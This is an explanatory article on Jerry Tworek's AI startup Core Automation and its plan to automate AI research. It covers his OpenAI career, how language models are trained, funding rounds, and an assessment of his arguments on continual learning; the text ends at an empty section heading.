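# Core Automation and Jerry Tworek's plan to automate AI research

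## Who Jerry Tworek is and why he left OpenAI

Core Automation is an AI company that Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, launched publicly in April 2026. It aims to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting with its own research into new ways for AI models to learn, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Tworek spent nearly seven years at OpenAI working on the methods his company now hopes to replace.

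### How a leading AI model is made

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network. It takes in text converted to numbers, performs a long series of simple calculations, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts numbers inside the network called weights, which store what it has learned. The network's architecture is the choice of which computations it performs and how they connect. Nearly every leading language model since 2017 has used the same architecture, the transformer.

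In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reduced the whole procedure to 200 lines of code. His miniature transformer learns to write first names by training on a list of 32,000. Its vocabulary has 27 symbols: the letters a to z and a marker for where a name starts or ends. The model has 4,192 weights, compared with hundreds of billions in a large modern model, and they start as small random numbers.

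The distinguishing feature of a transformer is an operation called attention. Suppose the model has reached the second "m" of "emma" and must predict the next letter. For each letter so far, it has computed a key, which encodes what sort of information the letter contains, and a value, which is the information itself. For the current letter, it also computes a query, which encodes what information would be useful now, perhaps which vowels came recently. The model multiplies the query against every key, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. The key for "e" matches the query well, so information about the "e" reaches the second "m". After more arithmetic on the blend, the network outputs 27 probabilities.

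During training, the program measures how wrong those probabilities are by computing a loss for each letter, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the letter that actually came next. A model that guesses evenly among 27 symbols has a loss of −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much. The optimiser uses these results to shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Karpathy's program repeats this 1,000 times, with one name each time, and the loss falls to around 2.37, equivalent to giving the correct letter a probability of about 9%, up from 4%. That is enough for the model to invent plausible names such as "karia" and "vialan".

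Commercial developers do the same thing with a very large collection of text and other data, in a first and largest stage called pretraining. They then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, the model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning can work without examples to imitate as long as something can score the attempts, which is why it took hold first in mathematics and programming.

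After training, the developer fixes the weights and deploys the model. In Karpathy's example, the 4,192 weights stop changing after step 1,000. The program could then write a million names without changing them, and a user who objected that "vialan" is not a name could make the correction last only by running the training again. Large models can partly get around this through in-context learning, which means using information in the current conversation, including examples and corrections. But their weights still don't change, so a new conversation starts without that information unless someone supplies it again.

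Tworek left OpenAI to work on models' inability to learn from failure. In a podcast interview that The Decoder reported in *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he said that a model lacks a good mechanism to "update its beliefs and its internal knowledge based on failure". The missing ability is usually called continual learning, which means that a model keeps learning after deployment and gains new knowledge without losing the old.

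### Agents and the work of an AI researcher

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Given a bug report, a chatbot can suggest a fix, while an agent can open the files, make the change, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, described agents as increasingly capable and reliable, though still prone to basic errors that limit their use in many settings.

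Core Automation wants agents to do the work of its own researchers, much of which is repetitive. A researcher proposes an idea, codes it, runs the experiment, judges the result and chooses what to try next, a cycle called the research loop. With the names model, for example, a researcher might suspect that a different optimiser would speed up learning. To test this, they would change a few lines of code, rerun the 1,000 steps and compare the final loss with 2.37. A careful researcher would also repeat both versions from several random starting points, because one good run can be luck, and then check whether the advantage holds in a larger model.

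With 4,192 weights, all of this takes little compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. At the scale of a commercial model, a single comparison can take a great deal, so laboratories ration it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the rationing in a 2026 interview, published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He and his colleagues ask whether they understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether they can build on it later. They also set aside a large block of compute for the most scalable methods, even when smaller projects could use it more efficiently at that moment. Researchers with other ideas have to compete for the rest.

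### From futures trading to code models

Tworek came to AI from mathematics and finance. He grew up in Poland, took a master's degree at the University of Warsaw and spent five years in Amsterdam developing strategies for trading futures, according to Chinese media reports collected in TrendForce's *OpenAI Loses Key Reasoning Leader Jerry Tworek* (2026). His optimisation work there led him towards reinforcement learning. He joined OpenAI in 2019 as a research scientist in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, according to his profile on The Org, a directory of company staff.

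The company was small at the time, but accounts of its size differ. The notes to Core Memory's podcast interview with Tworek, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), put it at about thirty employees, but OpenAI (2019) gave its own headcount as around 100 in a March 2019 announcement. OpenAI's figure is safer because it dates from the time.

His first notable project there was a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube after training in simulation. He then moved to code, and writes on *Jerry Tworek's Homepage* that he started OpenAI's research into training large language models on it. He also writes that he carried out every stage of research for the model behind GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant released in June 2021, and that he was a primary contributor to Codex, a family of code-writing models that OpenAI opened to developers two months later. His team's work on code went into ChatGPT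 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. He had been vice president of research since 2022, according to *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (Panda, 2026).

Much of this is Tworek's own account of his part in large joint projects, and outsiders have few ways to check who did what. The publication record does support the outline. The bibliography dblp lists him as a co-author of the 2021 paper that introduced Codex and as eighth of twelve authors on another paper from that year, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A verifier here is a second model trained to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. The work that made his name returned to the idea of generating many attempts and picking out the good ones, on a larger scale.

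### What o1 changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model to come from the research of a team Tworek led on using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. Earlier chatbots tended to answer immediately, but o1 first wrote out a long chain of thought, working through the problem in ordinary language. Training adjusted the model so that this reasoning led to better answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck.

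o1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, especially in fields where a correct answer is easy to recognise. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics exam for American secondary-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. In competitive programming, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human contestants and o1 in the 89th. Human judges strongly preferred the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary language tasks.

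A pair of graphs mattered more to the rest of the industry. They showed o1's accuracy on the AIME rising steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, and also with the time the finished model worked on each problem. Until then, developers had improved models mainly by making pretraining runs larger. They now had two more ways to improve models with compute, but both required a lot of it, because the graphs plotted compute on a logarithmic scale and each equal step along the axis multiplied the amount used.

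In the same announcement, OpenAI reported entering a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the human limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs, chose 50 using tests and a learned score, and earned 213 points. Choosing 50 at random would have earned about 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection method, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could already write the better programs, but the system could not identify them without an outside judge to try them all.

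OpenAI measured these results itself, but the approach has held up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the reasoning systems that followed improved particularly in mathematics, coding and science. Tworek's team followed with o3 in April 2025, and he describes GPT-5, released that August, as heavily based on it. Matt Turck, who interviewed him for The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), described o1 as a tech demo that was good at puzzles and o3 as the shift to using tools. That shift led to agents that OpenAI built on o3: a new Codex that could edit a codebase on its own and submit the changes for review, and a general agent that used a computer and a web browser.

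Tworek is therefore well placed to know what reinforcement learning can do and how to build the agents that an automated laboratory would need. He has less of a record on the other half of Core Automation's programme. The projects listed on his homepage adapt and extend existing kinds of language models, using OpenAI's compute, and include neither a replacement for the transformer nor a working method of continual learning.

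### The departure

Tworek announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving. He told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". In the *Core Memory* interview, recorded a few days later, he said he had found it hard to keep doing risky, pioneering work as the company became more conservative. The Decoder's summary of that conversation, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, adds that he blamed the priority OpenAI gave to metrics such as user growth.

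A more specific account appeared a month later in a Financial Times article, which The Irish Times carried as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to Tworek told the newspaper that he had wanted to work on continual learning, that the leadership had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and that the disagreement ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture was more promising. The sources were all anonymous, and the article does not state how much computing power Tworek had asked for or what experiments he meant to run with it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the refusal was sensible.

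OpenAI disputed the broader claim that it was turning away from long-term research. Mark Chen, its chief research officer and one of Tworek's co-authors on the 2021 verifier paper, replied that foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". That may well be true without contradicting Tworek's account, since a laboratory can spend most of its compute on research and still turn down a particular line of it. Pachocki's practice of protecting the most scalable methods would tend to lead to such refusals.

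Pachocki has since given his own view of continual learning, without mentioning Tworek, in an interview published by The Transcript Desk. He agreed that it is the goal but said he was "a little confused" by the enthusiasm for new laboratories devoted to it. He argued that language models already learn in context, and that the reason for scaling up both pretraining and reinforcement learning is to make them better at it. On this view, a model with fixed weights can keep learning if it uses its context well enough. Tworek, by contrast, wants models whose internal knowledge changes with experience. Experiments could settle the disagreement, but neither man has published one that does.

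Tworek and OpenAI are much closer on automation itself. Replying to the Financial Times, Chen mentioned a research roadmap "towards an automated researcher". OpenAI had already set targets of building a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

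## What is on record about Core Automation

Tworek was raising money for his own automated laboratory within four weeks of announcing he would leave OpenAI. Core Automation has since published a short description of itself and made one known regulatory filing. It has disclosed little else, so most of what outsiders know about its plans and finances comes from press reports on private documents and negotiations.

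### The January pitch

The earliest of these reports, The Information's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher's Startup Targets Up to $1 Billion in Funding*, had appeared by 31 January 2026. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* summarised it shortly afterwards. Tworek was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion to build models that would need 100 times less training data and learn continuously from experience. The long-term plan was for AI agents to develop products for the company, starting with industrial automation, then "self-replicating factories", biological machines and eventually terraforming planets.

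Karpathy's names model illustrates the data target. It trained on 1,000 names, so a learning algorithm that needed 100 times less data would reach the same loss with ten. As reported, the target leaves out which existing model is the baseline and how much compute the new method may use. The amount of compute matters because a developer can often use less data by using more compute, for instance by training on the same examples many times. A hundredfold reduction in data at equal compute would be a much bigger achievement than one that required far more compute.

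Flapping Airplanes, another new laboratory trying to make models learn from less data, estimates that humans are between 100,000 and a million times more data-efficient than current models. By that estimate, a model that met Tworek's target of a hundredfold reduction in data would still need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person.

Two further details of the pitch come second-hand from *AI Startup Funding*, a post by AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications. The post reports that Tworek planned a single model named Ceres, which would keep learning while in use. It also cites The Information for the statement that he was willing to rethink training methods "up to and including gradient descent". Gradient descent is the method Karpathy's program uses to adjust its weights to lower the loss, and nearly all modern neural networks learn this way. Most optimisers are refinements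 of gradient descent, so replacing it would be a more radical step than designing a better optimiser.

Both details may well be accurate, but The Decoder's summary does not include the name Ceres, and it mentions replacing gradient descent only as an idea of Flapping Airplanes. AI CERTs also describes update rules that adjust their own learning rates and a biologically inspired method for protecting old memories. It attributes the memory method to "internal notes" without explaining who saw them, so neither claim deserves much confidence.

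A pitch is also meant to persuade investors. The January reports are good evidence of what Tworek wanted to attempt at the time, but the company almost certainly had no results of its own yet, and he may have changed the plan since.

### When the company began

Published accounts of the founding date conflict. AI CERTs described the company as less than a month old when it was seeking its first funding. The Decoder later reported in *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise* that Tworek had founded it "just six weeks ago", which would mean April. April can't be right if the company was already pitching to investors in January, but it roughly matches the public launch. Tworek most likely set up the company in January 2026 and worked out of public view until April. Incorporation records would give the exact day, but the company has not made them public.

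### What the company claims

Core Automation announced itself on Tuesday 21 April. It called itself "the world's most automated AI lab" from the first day, according to Business Insider's *New AI lab Core Automation 'nerdsniped' researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind*. At the time, The Decoder reported the company's claims about its research, approach, vision and team.

The company says it is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers. An architecture scales better if it gains more from each increase in size and compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute cuts a transformer's loss by 10% and a new architecture's by 15%. The new architecture could start with a loss 10% higher and still overtake the transformer after two such increases. A design that wins on small models can also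 lose its lead on large ones, so a single comparison can't establish that one architecture scales better. The company would have to train both designs at several sizes, with the same data and compute, and show that the gap moves in its favour, but it has published no such comparison.

Core Automation's approach is to automate its own research before anyone else's. The fullest description is in *Core Automation*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. According to the profile, a researcher picks out a repetitive task, such as reviewing papers, setting up an experiment, running evaluations or debugging. An agent carries it out, people review what worked and what didn't, and their observations are used to improve the next version of the system. Human researchers still choose the hypotheses and make decisions about architecture. Sacra names no source for this account.

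There is no agreed way to measure whether a laboratory is the most automated in the world. Possible measures include the share of code that agents write, the share of experiments that run without human help, and the number of sound results per researcher. These could rank the same laboratories quite differently. For example, agents might write nearly all of a laboratory's code while its researchers still spend their days choosing experiments and checking results. Core Automation has not said which measure it has in mind or given a figure for any of them, so being the most automated is, for now, an ambition.

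The same is true of the vision of small teams with capable agents doing work that used to take entire organisations. The company could eventually provide evidence for this by producing results that normally require a much larger staff.

### The people it has hired

Core Automation describes its team as a mixture of experts in frontier models (the most capable available), optimisation and systems engineering. Business Insider reported that it had "nerdsniped" researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, using slang for capturing someone's attention with a problem too interesting to leave alone. Besides Tworek, the chief executive, the founding group reportedly includes Joanne Jang, a former general manager at OpenAI, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Ex-OpenAI VP Launches Core Automation*, which relied on Business Insider's reporting.

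The company has hired researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is some of the better outside evidence in its favour. They left access to far more compute than a new company can offer, presumably after hearing more about the plan than the public has, and they can judge it better than most investors. But they may have joined for other reasons, including a large share in a young company and the freedom to choose their own projects. Their decision shows that they thought the problem was worth working on, but they could still expect the attempt to fail.

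### The money

The company raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion in its first known funding round. Tworek had reportedly sought five to ten times that amount in January. He may have lowered his target or decided to raise the money in stages, but public reports don't show which. Sacra lists the AI chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firms Spark Capital and Accel among the reported investors, and says nobody has publicly named a lead investor.

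A valuation is calculated from the price investors pay for a small part of a company. If they pay $100 million for a tenth of the shares, the whole company is worth $1 billion at that price, although nobody has offered $1 billion for it. Reports also differ in whether they give a pre-money valuation, which excludes the new investment, or a post-money valuation, which includes it. The first investors received 10% of Core Automation if the $1 billion was post-money, or about 9% if it was pre-money.

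Within weeks, in May, the company was in early discussions to raise between $300 million and $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, according to Sacra. The Decoder described this figure as a target. The company published nothing between the two valuations that would explain the fourfold rise. Investors may have seen private results, or they may have responded to the new hires and the general demand for shares in AI companies.

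On 13 August, Axios reported that Core Automation was looking to raise up to $500 million, citing a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filing is better evidence than an anonymous account of a negotiation, because a company answers to the SEC for what it files. The amount matches the top of the range from May, which suggests this was the same round.

"Up to" matters because a company may have raised far less than the total in its filing. Axios did not specify which form Core Automation had filed, but companies usually report private fundraising on Form D, a short notice due within 15 days of the first sale of shares. It gives the total the company hopes to raise and the amount it has sold so far. In an unrelated example, Innolope's *NovaCore Core Assets INC* records a company that had raised $57,500 of a planned $175 million. If Core Automation filed a Form D,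 it had probably begun selling shares by August, but the $500 million was only a ceiling. Form D does not require a valuation, so it would not confirm the $4 billion either.

By early December 2026 there was no public report that the round had closed. Private companies often finish a round without announcing it, so Core Automation may have the money already. Outside accounts still support a total of only the original $100 million. If the company sold the full amount in the August filing, it would have raised $600 million, within the range Tworek first sought.

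How long $100 million lasts depends mostly on compute. The company has no revenue, and its main costs are researchers and compute, according to Sacra. Sacra warns that the money could run out before automation makes the laboratory productive enough to cover its costs. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* shows the sums involved at the largest scale. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, plans to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, and $1 billion would have covered only a fraction of the cost.

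Core Automation has announced nothing on that scale and may not need it at first. A team can try out a new learning algorithm on small models with fairly little compute. But it eventually has to train large models to show that an architecture scales better than the transformer. Tworek no longer has to ask OpenAI's leadership for that compute, but he does have to raise the money for it.

### What other new laboratories are worth

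Investors have valued several young AI laboratories highly even though they have little or nothing to sell. The table compares Core Automation with three of them. The figures for Flapping Airplanes come from Stanciuc (2026), *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, and those for Thinking Machines Lab come from The Next Web. The entry for Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*.

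| Laboratory | Date | Money | Valuation | Public model or product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Automation | By May 2026 | $100 million raised | $1 billion | None |
| Core Automation | May 2026 | $300–500 million sought | About $4 billion | None |
| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | $180 million raised | About $1.5 billion | None |
| Flapping Airplanes | October 2026 | $1 billion raised | $6 billion | None |
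| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion raised | $12 billion | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | September 2026 | $5–6 billion sought | At least $40 billion | An open model and a paid training service |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2025 | $2 billion raised | $32 billion | None |

Flapping Airplanes is the closest match to Core Automation, since its founders also want to replace the way models learn. Its valuation quadrupled too, though over nine months and in a round that raised the money. In January it was discussing new loss functions and alternatives to gradient descent. By October, Stanciuc reported, it was also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Its co-founder Asher Spector said that getting 10% more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". Such software could earn money even if the research on learning fails. Analysts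 at Sacra suggest that Core Automation could similarly earn money by selling its internal research agents to drug and semiconductor companies, but the company has announced no such plan.

The history of Thinking Machines Lab is a reason to be careful with reports of funding talks. In September 2026, The Information first reported that the company was raising more than $1 billion, then revised the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion. The Next Web showed that other outlets kept repeating the first figure. The company had also sought a valuation of $50 billion or more in late 2025, but those talks ended without a deal. Core Automation's $4 billion figure is also a price under discussion, and no public document shows that anyone has paid it.

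Thinking Machines Lab also shows how quickly a founding team can break up. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left in January 2026, with Zoph returning to OpenAI. The departures were part of the reason the $50 billion attempt failed. The company has since recovered. It released a large open model called Inkling in July, and people close to it put its annual revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Core Automation has no model or revenue, so more of its value depends on its staff, and losing a few senior researchers would hurt it more.

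Nvidia has invested in Core Automation, Flapping Airplanes and Thinking Machines Lab. Its backing helps a company that needs scarce chips, but it is weaker evidence about the science than it may seem. All three companies buy Nvidia's hardware or are likely to, so some of its investment should return as sales. Nvidia could benefit from investing in a laboratory that never found a better learning algorithm.

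Investors have also funded many laboratories at once. In August 2026, Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026) listed a $1.1 billion round for River AI, an open-source company led by the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. It also listed $30 million, at a valuation of $500 million, for Pathway, which is working on a "post-transformer architecture". In November, Noeri, a laboratory led by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, raised $110 million (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean started with colleagues to speed up science with AI, raised a first round of $1.2 billion, according to a Financial Times report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. These laboratories have different and partly competing theories of what should come next.

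Backing them can still be rational, because venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to make up for the losses. If an investor thinks a laboratory has a 1 in 25 chance of becoming worth $100 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, a valuation of $4 billion would be fair, ignoring the years of waiting and the shares that later investors will receive. The investor would accept that valuation despite being 96% sure of losing everything. Investors can therefore place a high value on Tworek's company while believing that his plan will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough.

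Investors in a private company can question its founders and may see unpublished results, so their willingness to invest at this valuation suggests that they found no obvious reason to decline. Selling shares at a high price also lets a company buy more compute and offer more to recruits while giving up less ownership. But a valuation cannot show that a learning algorithm works, or how much of the research loop agents are running.

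### What it has published

As of early December 2026, more than seven months after its launch, Core Automation has no known scientific paper, model, code release, benchmark result or commercial product. In May, Sacra found no product, price list, public API or way to sign up.

The company has ordinary reasons to keep quiet. If it found a better learning algorithm, publishing it would give the method to competitors with much more compute. Research on new architectures can also take more than seven months to produce anything worth publishing, and Safe Superintelligence had released no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in the year after its launch. The silence is therefore weak evidence that the research is going badly, though it leaves nobody outside the company able to check its progress.

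Sakana AI, which Sacra considers Core Automation's closest competitor among smaller laboratories, has been less private. It also works on alternatives to the transformer and on automating machine-learning research, and it has published peer-reviewed work on research that AI systems generated. Core Automation could give outsiders something to assess without revealing a new algorithm. For example, it could publish the share of its experiments that agents complete without help and how often a human reviewer later rejects the result.

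Tworek spoke at Auto Research Build Day in summer 2026. According to AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, he described the path from the first code-writing models to automated AI laboratories.

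## Tworek's argument in his interviews

Tworek has explained his thinking mainly in interviews and talks. Two podcasts from January 2026, just after he left OpenAI, contain most of his criticism of current AI methods. He made the case for an automated laboratory that summer, in a conversation at AGI House and an interview with the show MTS. He hasn't set out the whole argument in one place, but it amounts to seven premises:

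1. Models get very good at what developers train them to do but generalise poorly, meaning that they do much worse on tasks unlike their training (*Unsupervised Learning*, 29 January).
2. A model that gets stuck has no good way to learn from its failure (*Unsupervised Learning*, 29 January).
3. Training is fragile, which makes it hard to let a model keep learning after deployment (*Unsupervised Learning*, 29 January).
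4. Competition makes large laboratories copy one another, so few people look for different methods (Core Memory, 22 January).
5. Manual work is the bottleneck in AI research, and agents can cut months of it to days (MTS, August).
6. As agents produce more ideas than people can inspect, the bottleneck moves to verification, which means checking that a result is real and holds outside the test that produced it (AGI House, summer).
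7. AI will fully automate AI research within two years (MTS, August).

If current methods are limited and large laboratories won't look for alternatives, there is a reason to start a new laboratory, and a small one has a chance of succeeding if agents can do most of the research.

### What his testimony is worth

Tworek led the team that made reinforcement learning work for language models. He has seen failed training runs and arguments over compute that OpenAI never made public, so his views on how training behaves and how a large laboratory makes decisions deserve serious attention. In January he also argued, against the interest of his own reputation, that the methods he was famous for would not be enough.

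Tworek already had a financial interest in his argument at the time of the second podcast. He had no product, but within two days of the episode The Information had reported that he was seeking up to $1 billion for a company built on the same criticisms. An unsigned summary of the podcast, *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), overlooks this interest when it calls the conversation valuable because he had "no product to sell and no position to defend". His interest was clear by August, when he gave MTS his two-year forecast and Axios reported Core Automation's filing to raise up to $500 million.

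A forecast that would raise the value of Tworek's shares needs more independent support than his description of how a training run goes wrong, even though he may well have founded the company because he already held these views.

The sources for Tworek's words also vary in reliability. The Decoder and the unsigned summary agree on the main quotations from *Unsupervised Learning*. A longer summary of the Core Memory episode, *Why One of OpenAI's Top Researchers Walked Away* (2026), is less reliable. It attributes to Ilya Sutskever the view that "the age of research is ending", but the subtitle of his own November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, describes a move from the age of scaling to the age of research. Quotations from Tworek that appear only in the longer summary may be garbled too.

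### Poor generalisation

Tworek thinks AI models are still improving. He says pretraining gives a model a broad picture of the world through language, reinforcement learning adds particular skills, and there are "basically no limits" to how far either can improve a model on its training objective. Every quarter, he says, each laboratory finds out what its last model was bad at, adds data for it and releases a better one. He calls this loop powerful but slow, and wants a method that learns more from less data. He thinks more reinforcement learning might still lead to good generalisation, but leans towards the view that something new is needed.

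Others share the diagnosis. Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. But Sutskever, Sutton and Javed have also founded laboratories to build something different, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from people with no commercial stake.

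The uneven abilities of current models are better evidence. Karpathy told The Decoder that progress in coding and other easily checked work doesn't carry over smoothly to less measurable tasks, and that models are worse at "anything that feels softer." Tworek attributes the difference to feedback, which reinforcement learning needs and which activities like writing novels or running a company barely provide. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, while a novelist may wait years to learn whether a book was good, and a founder five to ten years to learn whether an early decision was wise or lucky.

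This explanation doesn't settle how much is wrong with the learning algorithm itself. A developer could find better signals for writing or management and train on them, as developers did for mathematics. Tworek's best reply is that a learner that generalised well wouldn't need a new signal for every skill. His example of what models should eventually manage is an expert surgeon who departs from established practice and succeeds with something nobody has done before, which no set of earlier cases could have included.

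### Stuck models and the mathematics of 2026

Tworek said in January that when current models fail, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly". A user can paste in error messages, rephrase the request or offer encouragement, but the model tends to stay stuck. He said he would not call a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, until it could work through such failures. In support of his view, The Decoder cited Apple research in which reasoning models failed on problems outside the patterns of their training.

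Since then, AI has solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements have more such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also found with AI, settling a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

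A system limited to its first idea would be very unlikely to solve either problem. If Tworek meant that models can't move on from a failed approach, the claim no longer holds in mathematics. It was already doubtful when he made it, because OpenAI had reported in 2024 that his own o1 had learned to change approach when stuck. In the same January interview, he granted that models could prove new theorems, although the problems solved since are far harder than any he could have had in mind.

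His better defence is that a system can persist without learning. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. A developer with enough compute and a way to recognise a correct answer will probably get one, even though the last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

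Blind repetition can't be the whole explanation, however. By July 2026, people had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that a certain kind of map built from polynomials can always be reversed by another such map. Checking the counterexample takes little more than calculating one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. But the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. The search must have had good guidance from the model's training, the people using it, or earlier attempts.

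A model can use earlier attempts without changing its weights. It can keep a record of failed approaches in its context and avoid them. Pachocki thinks developers should improve this kind of learning. It doesn't last beyond the context, and only that part of Tworek's claim holds.

That hardly matters for a problem that fits into one long run. It could matter more in a research programme with thousands of experiments over months, where an experienced researcher gradually develops a sense of what tends to work. A laboratory could test this by giving one agent a full written record of its failures, updating the weights of another on the same failures, and comparing how well they do on new experiments with equal compute. If the written record worked just as well, Core Automation would have much less reason to look for a new learning algorithm.

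### Fragile training and fixed steps

Tworek describes training as a "fundamentally fragile process". Without a lot of effort to keep it on course, a large run "explodes". Small models can fail in the same way. If the optimiser in Karpathy's names model changed the weights too much at each step, the loss could climb above 3.3, making the model worse than one that gives every character the same probability. In a laboratory, engineers can notice this, stop the run and return to an earlier copy of the weights. A model that learned from every conversation would change constantly, with nobody checking each update.

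Tworek argues that people are far more robust than models. People rarely "start talking gibberish" after taking in a new piece of information, while models do so fairly often.

Tworek's inside knowledge matters most on this point, because few people have watched so many large training runs. But laboratories do finish those runs, so fragility makes learning difficult but not impossible. A developer could also collect a day's experience, train a copy of the model on it overnight and test the copy before releasing it. That would be slower and clumsier than human learning, but users would get a model that improves from experience, and engineers could still reverse a bad update.

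Tworek suspects that nobody has solved continual learning because only a few laboratories can afford research at the scale it requires, and they have been working on other things. If he is right, the $100 million that Core Automation is known to have raised may not be enough.

He also objects to the transformer itself. According to the longer summary of the Core Memory episode, he dislikes that it does the same number of processing steps for every token (each piece of text it reads or writes) and would prefer a system that could put more computation into harder problems. The number of steps per token is fixed, but reasoning models already use more computation on hard problems by writing more tokens, an approach o1 made famous. A new architecture might do the same with less computation, but only an experiment could show that.

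### Why large laboratories look alike

Tworek told Core Memory that the major laboratories were all optimising the same technology, and that most users couldn't tell their best models apart. On *Unsupervised Learning* he compared them to makers of commercial aircraft, whose planes look alike because the companies face the same economic pressures. Customers can switch at any time, so a laboratory that moves compute from its next model to a risky idea may lose business that quarter. High salaries also make researchers cautious. As The Decoder summarised his view, they don't want to risk their jobs, so they pursue short-term successes. Laboratories also organise research into fixed areas, which makes it hard to work on an idea that spans more than one.

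Anonymous sources gave the Financial Times a similar account of Tworek's own dispute over compute at OpenAI. But laboratories may stay with the transformer because the alternatives they tried were worse, just as aircraft look alike partly because engineers have found a shape that flies well. An outsider may not be able to tell whether a laboratory is choosing sensibly or is too timid to try something else. Tworek admits that the trade-off has no real solution, since nobody knows the value of what they haven't tried.

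His own career provides a counterexample. By his account, OpenAI, a large laboratory, took the kind of risk that he says competition discourages when it committed to reasoning models before they had a clear commercial use. He also says that being first with a breakthrough can give a company a powerful, lasting lead, which is a strong commercial reason to explore. He could reply that o1 still used a transformer and added to pretraining without replacing it, so the project left most of the existing system in place.

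The claim has also weakened. In January, he regretted that there was almost nowhere to work outside the mainstream. Investors have since put large sums into laboratories such as Flapping Airplanes, Pathway and his own.

Tworek has also been quoted as saying, more bluntly, that deep learning research "is done". The earliest known source, The Decoder's report on Core Automation's launch in April 2026, quotes those two words without the rest of the sentence or the occasion. Taken literally, the remark is odd from someone starting a company to research new architectures, which would probably still be deep neural networks. His January interviews suggest a milder meaning, that the existing recipe works so predictably that improving it has become engineering. He may also have meant that people will soon stop doing the research by hand. The quote is too short to support any premise in his argument.

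### From manual work to verification

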